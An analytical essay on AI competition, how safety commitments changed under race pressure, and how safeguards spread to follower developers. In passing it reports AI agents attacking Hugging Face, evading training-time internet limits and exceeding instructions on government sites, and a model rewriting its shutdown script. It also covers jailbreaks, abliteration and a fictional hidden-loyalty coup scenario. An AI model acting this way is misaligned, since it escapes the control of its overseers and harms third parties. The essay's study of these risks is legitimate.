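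**Teams as single decision-makers.** Each team in these models weighs a disaster against victory as one person would. A real company has managers, investors and staff who want different things, and a state may fear a disaster less than its citizens do. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. But none of the models includes disagreement inside a team. Δ/e is the most safety a leader can adopt without losing, and in the original model the leader uses all of it. If a manager's bonus depends on the launch date, a company with a year's lead may be no more careful than one with a week's lead.

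## What developers have done about safety under competition

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader takes only as many precautions as its margin allows. The leading American companies were no more than about three months apart in 2026, so by that logic they should have been cutting safety work. There are some signs that they did, mostly in promises they have dropped. Yet in the same year OpenAI paused training twice, and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

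### Shorter reviews and a disputed team

The Decoder mentions reports from early 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had struck a good balance. A shorter review isn't necessarily less thorough, because OpenAI had automated many of its tests. But the pace of releases makes a long review a competitive disadvantage. At the recent rate, about four new models would come out during a wait as long as the one before GPT-4's release.

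Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times story that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if the story is right, OpenAI may have disbanded the team for reasons unrelated to competition.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability before deploying it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development.

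In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its safety requirements, saying it "may adjust" them if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for disinformation risks voluntary.

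The exception makes some sense for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, blocking the same help in OpenAI's model protects few people. The exception makes much less sense for misalignment, because a second uncontrollable system adds its own chance of disaster. The condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards against misalignment, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition holds. If several careful developers adopted the same exception, one reckless release could lower standards at all of them.

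In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains, the company announced plans in August to revise the framework, and on 1 September it used the existing version to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical in hacking, the first of its models to get that rating.

Anthropic changed its rules more. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic made narrower revisions in 2025. It added a threshold for help with weapons programmes in March, and in May it stopped requiring its current security standard to cover sophisticated insiders because it said its models weren't yet dangerous enough to warrant that.

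On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, and Semafor cites an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

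Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore changed its promise in response to competition before it had to choose between pausing and keeping up.

The version that took effect on 8 July makes the remaining promises depend on rivals. These promises mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

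| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until the lead is gone |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
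| A close rival has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three and covers the case where competition puts the most pressure on safety. Anthropic does write that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no promise applies. The promise in the first row may rarely take effect, because it requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, and competitors keep their best models secret.

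### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. Early evidence also suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It used the time to strengthen its training environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs. Staff are now expected to stop a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

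Anthropic didn't follow. It said it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, and that demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

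The second pause was broader but shorter. OpenAI announced it in late September, after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and ended it on 1 October. The pause included training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

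Before the pause ended, OpenAI published guidelines calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues (OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

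These pauses count against a simple version of the race model, because OpenAI stopped when its rivals were very close. But it stopped only after its own agents had got out of control, and lawmakers were already pressing the industry to slow down. Neither pause lasted more than two weeks, and the first covered only part of OpenAI's training. The pauses are better evidence that a company will react to an alarming incident than that it will give up its place in the race to prevent one.

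### Spending a lead on safety

A leader could instead use part of its margin to slow down before anything goes wrong. Aschenbrenner argues for this in Situational Awareness. If the United States has a healthy lead over China, it can use some of that lead to do extra alignment work while AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. He thinks a two-year lead would leave enough time for this, but a two-month lead would leave no room for safety. This is one of his reasons for wanting American laboratories to guard their secrets much better.

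*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others, describes a fictional American company that finds signs that its best AI is misaligned when a Chinese rival is only about two months behind. In one ending, the company carries on, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and builds a safer system whose reasoning people can read. The government also gives it the computing power of other American companies, which helps it stay ahead of China, since its original lead was not quite enough to allow for the slowdown.

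The closest real case is Anthropic's decision to move the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in November 2026. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*) and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards rules that Amodei wants Congress to impose on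 everyone.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. How much could a company afford? Suppose it is M months ahead and wants to keep K months of that lead. If it works at a fraction r of its normal speed while its rival carries on as before, it can do so for t months:

t = (M − K) / (1 − r)

The table gives t for a lead of four months. The last column assumes that monitoring adds 20% to the company's total computing cost and slows progress in proportion, to five-sixths of normal speed.

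| Lead to keep | Complete stop | Half speed | 20% monitoring cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 8 months | 24 months |
| 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |

A complete six-week stop would use about a third of a four-month lead. Anthropic probably gave up less than that, because it delayed only one stage of one model and its other research could continue. The table also shows that a company with a modest lead can sustain permanent monitoring for a year or more, but not a long halt.

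The calculation requires the company to know its lead. If it believes it is four months ahead but is only two, stopping for three months puts it a month behind. A cautious company would therefore plan for the low end of its estimate, which for the leading American companies in 2026 was close to zero. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify K either, since the company promises to delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead," without giving a number of months.

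It's hard to tell how much rivals influenced any of these decisions. There are only three slowdowns, the companies reported their own motives, and Anthropic's delay isn't over. All three happened with competitors close behind, so nobody can compare them with what the same companies would have done with a year's lead. OpenAI says its pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), which suggests it might have stopped for longer without rivals. Better security for weights also protects Anthropic's business, so Anthropic might have wanted some of that work anyway.

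Competition can also encourage caution. Amodei says that many people join Anthropic because of its safety practices, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible when researchers are scarce, although Amodei is not a neutral source. This pressure can work only for practices that recruits can see, so a company could still quietly shorten a test that nobody outside knows about.

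### Slowing down together

If several companies slowed down at once, none would lose its place to the others. In July 2026, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition acknowledging that no laboratory could slow down alone without falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording. By September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff at a meeting about a voluntary pause that rivals would join.

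American antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree to slow down, because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. One company may slow down by itself, but if four agree to do so, customers wait longer for better products and cannot get them elsewhere. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one.

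On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement, but the suit gives lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a pause in private. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

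Anthropic's policy avoids part of the problem because the company promises to match careful rivals without asking them for a promise in return. Legislation would avoid more of it. Amodei wants Congress to set speed limits on self-improving AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the same day as his essay, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

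A joint American slowdown would also change which lead limits how long the companies can stop. An American company that is three months ahead of its nearest domestic rival and wants to keep one month of that lead can stop for two. If all the American companies stopped together, the relevant lead would be the one over China, about six months for released models, so they could stop for five months and still keep one. President Trump has so far ruled that out. He told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. In the formula, that sets K equal to M, which leaves no time for a slowdown.

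## Whether safety practices spread as fast as capabilities

Even if the leading American companies slowed down together, followers would match today's best models within months. The danger depends partly on whether followers copy the leaders' safety practices along with their capabilities. If safeguards spread as fast as capabilities, a short lag between leaders and followers would give more people access to powerful models but keep much of the protection. If they spread more slowly, the same lag would lead to more misuse, and more developers might build a misaligned system without noticing.

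### What each practice asks of a follower

| Practice | What a follower has to do | Commercial reason to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Published alignment methods | Read the papers and repeat the training | Strong, since customers want a model that follows instructions |
| Evaluations | Run public tests and build private ones for hacking and biology | Moderate, since large customers ask for results but bad results delay products |
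| Refusal training | Collect dangerous requests and train the model to decline them | Mixed, since it prevents scandals but annoys honest users |
| Monitoring of users | Screen requests and investigate suspicious accounts | Some, since it also catches fraud and copying |
| Security of weights | Limit who can reach the files and how much data can leave | Strong for a closed model, weak for one the company will publish |
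| Risk policies | Set danger thresholds and decide who can stop a release | Weak, unless regulators or customers insist |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for the kinds of answers people prefer, spread quickly because a model trained without it makes a poor assistant. A serious test of whether a model helps with biological weapons is much harder to copy, because it requires specialists and secret questions, and it doesn't give the company that runs it anything to sell.

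### How safeguards get lost in copying

The developer of a closed model usually protects it in several layers. The model is trained to refuse some requests, separate filters screen its inputs and outputs, and staff can ban suspicious accounts. A rival that distils the model gets only its answers, which it uses to train its own model. Millions of answers to programming questions can teach the rival's model to program, but they reveal almost nothing about the filters or account checks. The rival can also delete any refusals before training.

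*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If Graphistry is right, GLM-5.2 acquired those models' skills much more fully than their safeguards.

Refusals may sometimes spread by accident. On the Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3*, a user complained that the model's refusals used exactly the same language and reasoning as Claude's, and wished Z.ai had filtered them out. In *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*, another user, GrizzlyBear5678, complained of sometimes being unable to get anything done. Two complaints can't establish where the refusals came from, but they show why a company might want fewer of them.

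A model loses some of its protection when its developer publishes the weights. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a filter catches 90% of the rest. The developer's own service would then answer 1 dangerous request in 100, while a downloaded copy without the filter would answer 10 in 100. If someone then edited the weights to remove the refusals, a procedure known as "abliteration", the copy would answer nearly all of them.

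A real test suggests that filters can matter this much for misalignment too. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an evaluation by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without the provider's filters and 12% with them. A well-meaning company that downloads a model therefore has to replace those protections itself. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging and monitoring among the responsibilities of whoever runs the model.

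Later repairs don't reach downloaded copies either. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many subjects, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers of those closed models can repair them for every customer at once, but Z.ai can't repair a copy of GLM-5.2 on somebody else's computer.

### How followers' models behave in tests

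In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to build an attack when the request stated no malicious purpose. Its refusals held up even against the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. In biology, its safeguards were weaker than the American models' but stronger than those of the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

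The nonprofit SaferAI got a starker result. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Both sets of results would make sense if GLM-5.2 has mostly learned to recognise malicious wording. That would be a weak safeguard, because an attacker can leave that wording out.

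Refusing every such task also hinders defenders, who need to do much of the same work. Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during its breach because the safeguards on American models had kept them from helping.

CAISI's comparison may also overstate the difference between the companies, because CAISI tested the American models with their filters on and GLM-5.2 without any added filters. That is the right comparison for judging misuse by people who run GLM-5.2 themselves, but Z.ai's own service may be safer.

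GLM-5.2 did much better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document that an AI agent reads. None of 31 public attacks worked. Against attacks CAISI developed specially, it resisted longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American ones. Customers have reason to want this protection, because without it a stranger's email could take over their assistant.

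Older scores also show basic safeguards spreading further than demanding ones. *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, lists scores out of 1 for several developers. On a test of simple dangerous requests, DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 1.00. On HarmBench, a harder test, R1 scored 0.47 and GPT-5 0.98. R1 was seven months older, which may explain some of the gap. But Grok-4, from the American company xAI, scored only 0.40 on HarmBench, so being near the frontier in the United States doesn't guarantee strong safeguards.

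Concordia AI monitors models from 15 developers worldwide. In the third quarter of 2025, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on its safeguard tests, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. By May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

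### What followers disclose

A follower may run more tests than it publishes. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and just nine had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Many of the early models were far too weak to be dangerous, so the percentage is poor evidence of how companies treat their best models today.

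The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares Chinese, American and European developers. Seven experts graded them on evidence available by 3 June. The "current harms" grade includes safety benchmarks, privacy and watermarks. The "risk assessment" grade covers tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Developer | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
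|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba are only slightly behind OpenAI on current harms but fail on risk assessment. Regulation may explain some of this, since the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits Chinese rules on content labelling and incident reporting with making Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some measures. Nationality does not reliably predict the overall grades, as xAI and France's Mistral rank below Z.ai and Alibaba.

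These grades also depend on what companies disclose. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't, so the experts may have missed some safety work they haven't made public. The last column suggests that even the leaders have little worth copying on existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

DeepSeek had no published safety framework when the experts graded it. On 3 December it released a 12-page summary of its risk policy. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the main dangers the policy covers are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek now sorts its unreleased models into three risk tiers. It also requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights, which makes sense because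 a developer can withdraw an online model but can't recall published weights.

Before publishing weights, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones. This comparison can show how much danger a release would add. It could also weaken standards, as could OpenAI's exception for rivals' releases. If each developer may go slightly beyond the strongest open model, open models could become very dangerous through steps that each look minor.

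*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, removing hacking-related data from the model's training but keeping its general coding skills. This safeguard holds up better than refusals once people can download the model, because there is less hacking skill to unlock. Someone could still retrain the model on hacking data, and general coding skills already cover much of what hacking requires.

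### Z.ai's eleven-day delay

Z.ai, by contrast, had let GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities during training. When it announced the model on 14 August, it wrote that the weights "will be publicly available soon in two weeks" (quoted by SemiAnalysis). In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

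The weights of GLM-5.3 came out on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The licence requires a security review only from companies that sell access to the model and have over $10 billion in yearly revenue. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, has no such requirement. By 2 September, people had downloaded the two models about 536,000 times, though some people may have downloaded them more than once.

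*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai's partners had a short time to find and repair flaws, but after that attackers could use the model without anyone's permission. In Anthropic's tests, the safeguards that Z.ai strengthened during the delay were also easy to get around.

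### Why some safety practices spread

Followers can learn a good deal about safety practices from what leaders publish for free. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the controls its members use or are researching, along with their known limitations. It leaves out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture, which are harder to learn from a document.

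Chinese researchers also produce safety work. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a risk management framework, and DeepSeek uses its "red lines" in its own policy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests models for dangers such as hacking and self-replication, and tries ways to reduce them. Other companies can use these tests instead of inventing their own.

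Some safety methods spread because they improve the product. A coding agent that cheats on its tests instead of fixing the program is useless to customers, and the same behavior could be dangerous in a more powerful system. DeepSeek has worked on this problem, known as reward hacking, according to Concordia AI. Developers have less commercial incentive to adopt safeguards against rare disasters, because most customers will never notice those safeguards.

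Governments can give developers a reason to adopt safety practices. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that Chinese authorities have begun building a safety test that checks AI models for problems such as data leaks and false answers. This fits a remark by Stanford's Graham Webster, quoted by The Next Web, that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. That focus may be widening. In September, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warned that AI was starting to improve itself and might develop beyond human control. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* suggests that Beijing may also introduce graded rules for open models.

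Industry promises have done less. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, but one of them, Z.ai, still had not done so two years later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed similar domestic commitments in December 2024. DeepSeek took two years to publish its policy.

### How long a risk policy took to reach DeepSeek

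Risk policies are fairly easy to date because companies publish them. Leading companies began in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and DeepSeek followed about 39 months later. The best Chinese models trailed in general capability by only four to nine months.

The estimate is very rough, and other reasonable dates give quite different answers.

| Starting point | End point | Months |
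|---|---|---|
| Leaders' first risk policies, September 2023 | Chinese companies' joint commitments, December 2024 | 15 |
| DeepSeek's V3 model, December 2024 | DeepSeek's risk policy, December 2026 | 24 |
| Leaders' first risk policies, September 2023 | DeepSeek's risk policy, December 2026 | 39 |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3's weights, August 2026 | 4 |

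Starting from V3 may be fairer to DeepSeek, because a company far behind the frontier has little need for such a policy. DeepSeek may also have had private rules before it published any, and publishing rules doesn't prove that it follows them. Other followers were quicker. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks by late 2025.

In the last row, the practice of holding back a model because of its hacking skill appears to have spread about as fast as the skill itself, which AISI found to lag by four to seven months. But Anthropic waited nine weeks before releasing a similar model to the public, with safeguards, while Z.ai waited 11 days and gave up control of its model. The starting date is also debatable. If the practice is defined broadly enough to include OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of misuse, the lag is seven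 years.

Followers can also appear to catch up because the leaders have lowered their standards. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally by the time DeepSeek published its policy.

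## The trade-off between concentrated power and wide access

When followers copy a dangerous capability without its safeguards, the simplest remedy is to lengthen the lag before they get it. This gives defenders more time to prepare, but it also leaves whoever already has the capability unmatched for longer. If only one company can break into every major operating system, everyone else has to trust that company and any government able to give it orders. A shorter lag reduces the company's power by giving more people the same capability, including some criminals.

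### Two curves over lag

As the diffusion lag grows, the probability of a catastrophe from misuse falls and the probability of one from concentrated power rises. If the two catastrophes are mutually exclusive, the total probability of catastrophe is the sum of these probabilities.

In the invented figures below, misuse halves with every six months of lag, because defenders fix the worst weaknesses first. Also in these figures, the danger from concentrated power grows with the square of the lag, because others can still resist someone with a small lead.

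| Lag in months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 16% | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Concentrated power | 0% | 0.25% | 1% | 2.25% | 4% | 9% |
| Total | 16% | 8.25% | 5% | 4.25% | 5% | 9.25% |

A lag of about 18 months is safest here. The first year of lag removes three-quarters of the misuse risk and adds only one percentage point of risk from concentrated power. The third year reduces misuse risk by less than one percentage point and adds five points of risk from concentrated power.

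With differently shaped risk curves, an intermediate lag can be the worst choice. Suppose the only useful defence is a vaccine that takes 30 months to produce, so the risk from misuse is 16% if the lag is shorter than that and 2% if it is longer. Suppose also that a six-month lead is enough to dominate everyone else, so the risk from concentrated power jumps from zero to 10% at six months. The total risk is then 16% for lags under six months, 26% between 6 and 30 months, and 12% after that. A government that compromised on one year would face the full 26%.

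A safe middle exists only if the lag that defenders need is shorter than the lag that makes the leader dominant. Suppose defenders need ten months and get three months' warning, so they need a lag of at least seven months. Suppose the leader has no close rivals and becomes dominant once everyone else is a third of a takeoff behind. In a 36-month takeoff, the leader becomes dominant at a lag of 12 months, so any lag between 7 and 12 months is safe. In a 12-month takeoff, a four-month lag is enough for dominance, so no lag is safe. A faster takeoff can therefore remove the safe middle, unless faster AI also speeds up the defenders.

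### Who has to wait

Withholding a model may delay poorly funded defenders more than well-funded attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency or rich criminal group may steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign equivalent, while defenders with little money often can't do any of these. A single curve for misuse leaves out this difference because it treats the delay as equal for everyone.

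In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute for the unreleased AI model at a steady rate λ, so its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). With Commey's illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. After one year, attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance. Releasing the AI model immediately would raise both groups' chance of access to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders.

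That doesn't settle the case for release, because petty criminals who could never have found a substitute gain almost the full 100 points. Release can also help sophisticated attackers more than defenders. If defenders wait eight months on average and sophisticated attackers five years, release adds 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers.

Commey compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards is best in 44% of them, and giving selected defenders a head start before publishing is best in 31%. Permanent control is best in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they aren't probabilities. Wider ranges raise the share for permanent control to 32%.

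This model represents the danger of concentrated power only as a one-off penalty on control, which covers things like political capture of the developer. Commey's baseline sets the penalty to zero. As it rises from the low end of its range to the high end, the share of cases in which permanent control is best falls from 26% to 13%. The ranking of policies thus depends a good deal on a danger that nobody has measured.

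### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom analysed the trade-off in 2017, when most leading developers still published much of their research. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their data and computing power, and more of them end up near the frontier. This makes one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, but it also makes it harder for the leader to pause for safety work. Bostrom gives more weight to the second effect and tentatively concludes that a closer race increases existential risk overall.

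Open research may not spread power very widely. When algorithms are public, chips matter more, which favours existing governments and wealthy companies. Some people might prefer that to rule by whichever laboratory makes a breakthrough. But if many groups already have enough chips and lack only one idea, a small group that finds it could combine it with the public research and win. In that case, openness would make it more likely that a few people end up in control.

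Bostrom's answer also depends on what a developer is open about. He considers openness about safety methods "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers get constant feedback on what their systems can do but much less on whether those systems are safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders can correct them. Openness about goals helps too, because a rival that expects to share in the benefits has less reason to rush. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare, but it may intensify the race, and it shows a government when to take over a project.

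A developer could publish its research early on, when the information would spread anyway, and become secretive late in development. This would avoid much of the harm that openness does to safety. But rivals who know that a developer may stop sharing can't treat its openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons for openness.

### Restriction, wide access and fear of insiders

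*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping AI capabilities that could be used as weapons away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and restraining states through deterrence. If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

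The strategy could deal with both dangers if small groups gain AI capabilities only after a long lag and rival states stay strong enough to threaten sabotage. But the threat of sabotage offers little protection against a president or chief executive who uses AI to take over their own country, since rivals may not notice in time or may not care.

Supporters of wide access would rather let people check one another's power. In a 2015 interview that Bostrom quotes, Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying that if everyone has AI, no small group has a superpower. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, made a more careful case in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software and protection against airborne disease, without putting a central authority in charge. Better defences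 lower the misuse curve at every lag, which makes wide access safer. They don't help much in cases like Bostrom's imagined microorganism, which is cheap to make and too expensive to protect against.

Toner treats the lag as temporary in arguing for adaptation instead of non-proliferation, and falling costs support that view. Adaptation does less to protect against concentrated power, since measures such as hospital backups don't help prevent a coup.

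In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry most about people who already have access to advanced AI. Even dictators need soldiers and officials to obey them, and those people can refuse. Advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. A plotter might not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

In one scenario, Nathan Reeves, the fictional head of a single American AI project, replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and that build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. The armed forces test the later systems, find nothing wrong and deploy them, and Reeves eventually has robots surround the White House. Outside inspectors miss the hidden loyalty because the project's AI is far ahead of theirs. They might have found it if their AI had been less far behind.

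Having several leading companies reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. As AI takes over research, a company's own employees may also lose access to the best systems, leaving only a few executives with access. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend sharing capabilities with several independent groups and avoiding a single national project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

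### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it didn't plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free usage. One of the flaws the model found had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it.

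A restricted release can protect people who never use the model. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, its customers get the repair in an update. Anthropic later reported that it had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found what the model estimated were 6,202 serious flaws. So for widely used software, giving a few dozen defenders access to the model can provide much of the protection that giving it to millions would.

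They can do less for a factory or hospital that runs its own unusual software. Anthropic alone also decided who would get the world's best defensive tool, and most of its launch partners were large American companies. Outsiders also had to trust Anthropic's own use of the model.

### The American order of 12 June

Two months later, the US government itself tried to control access. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a few trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

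Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms the order and says it didn't affect the company's other models, which would include Mythos Preview. Anthropic switched off both new models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

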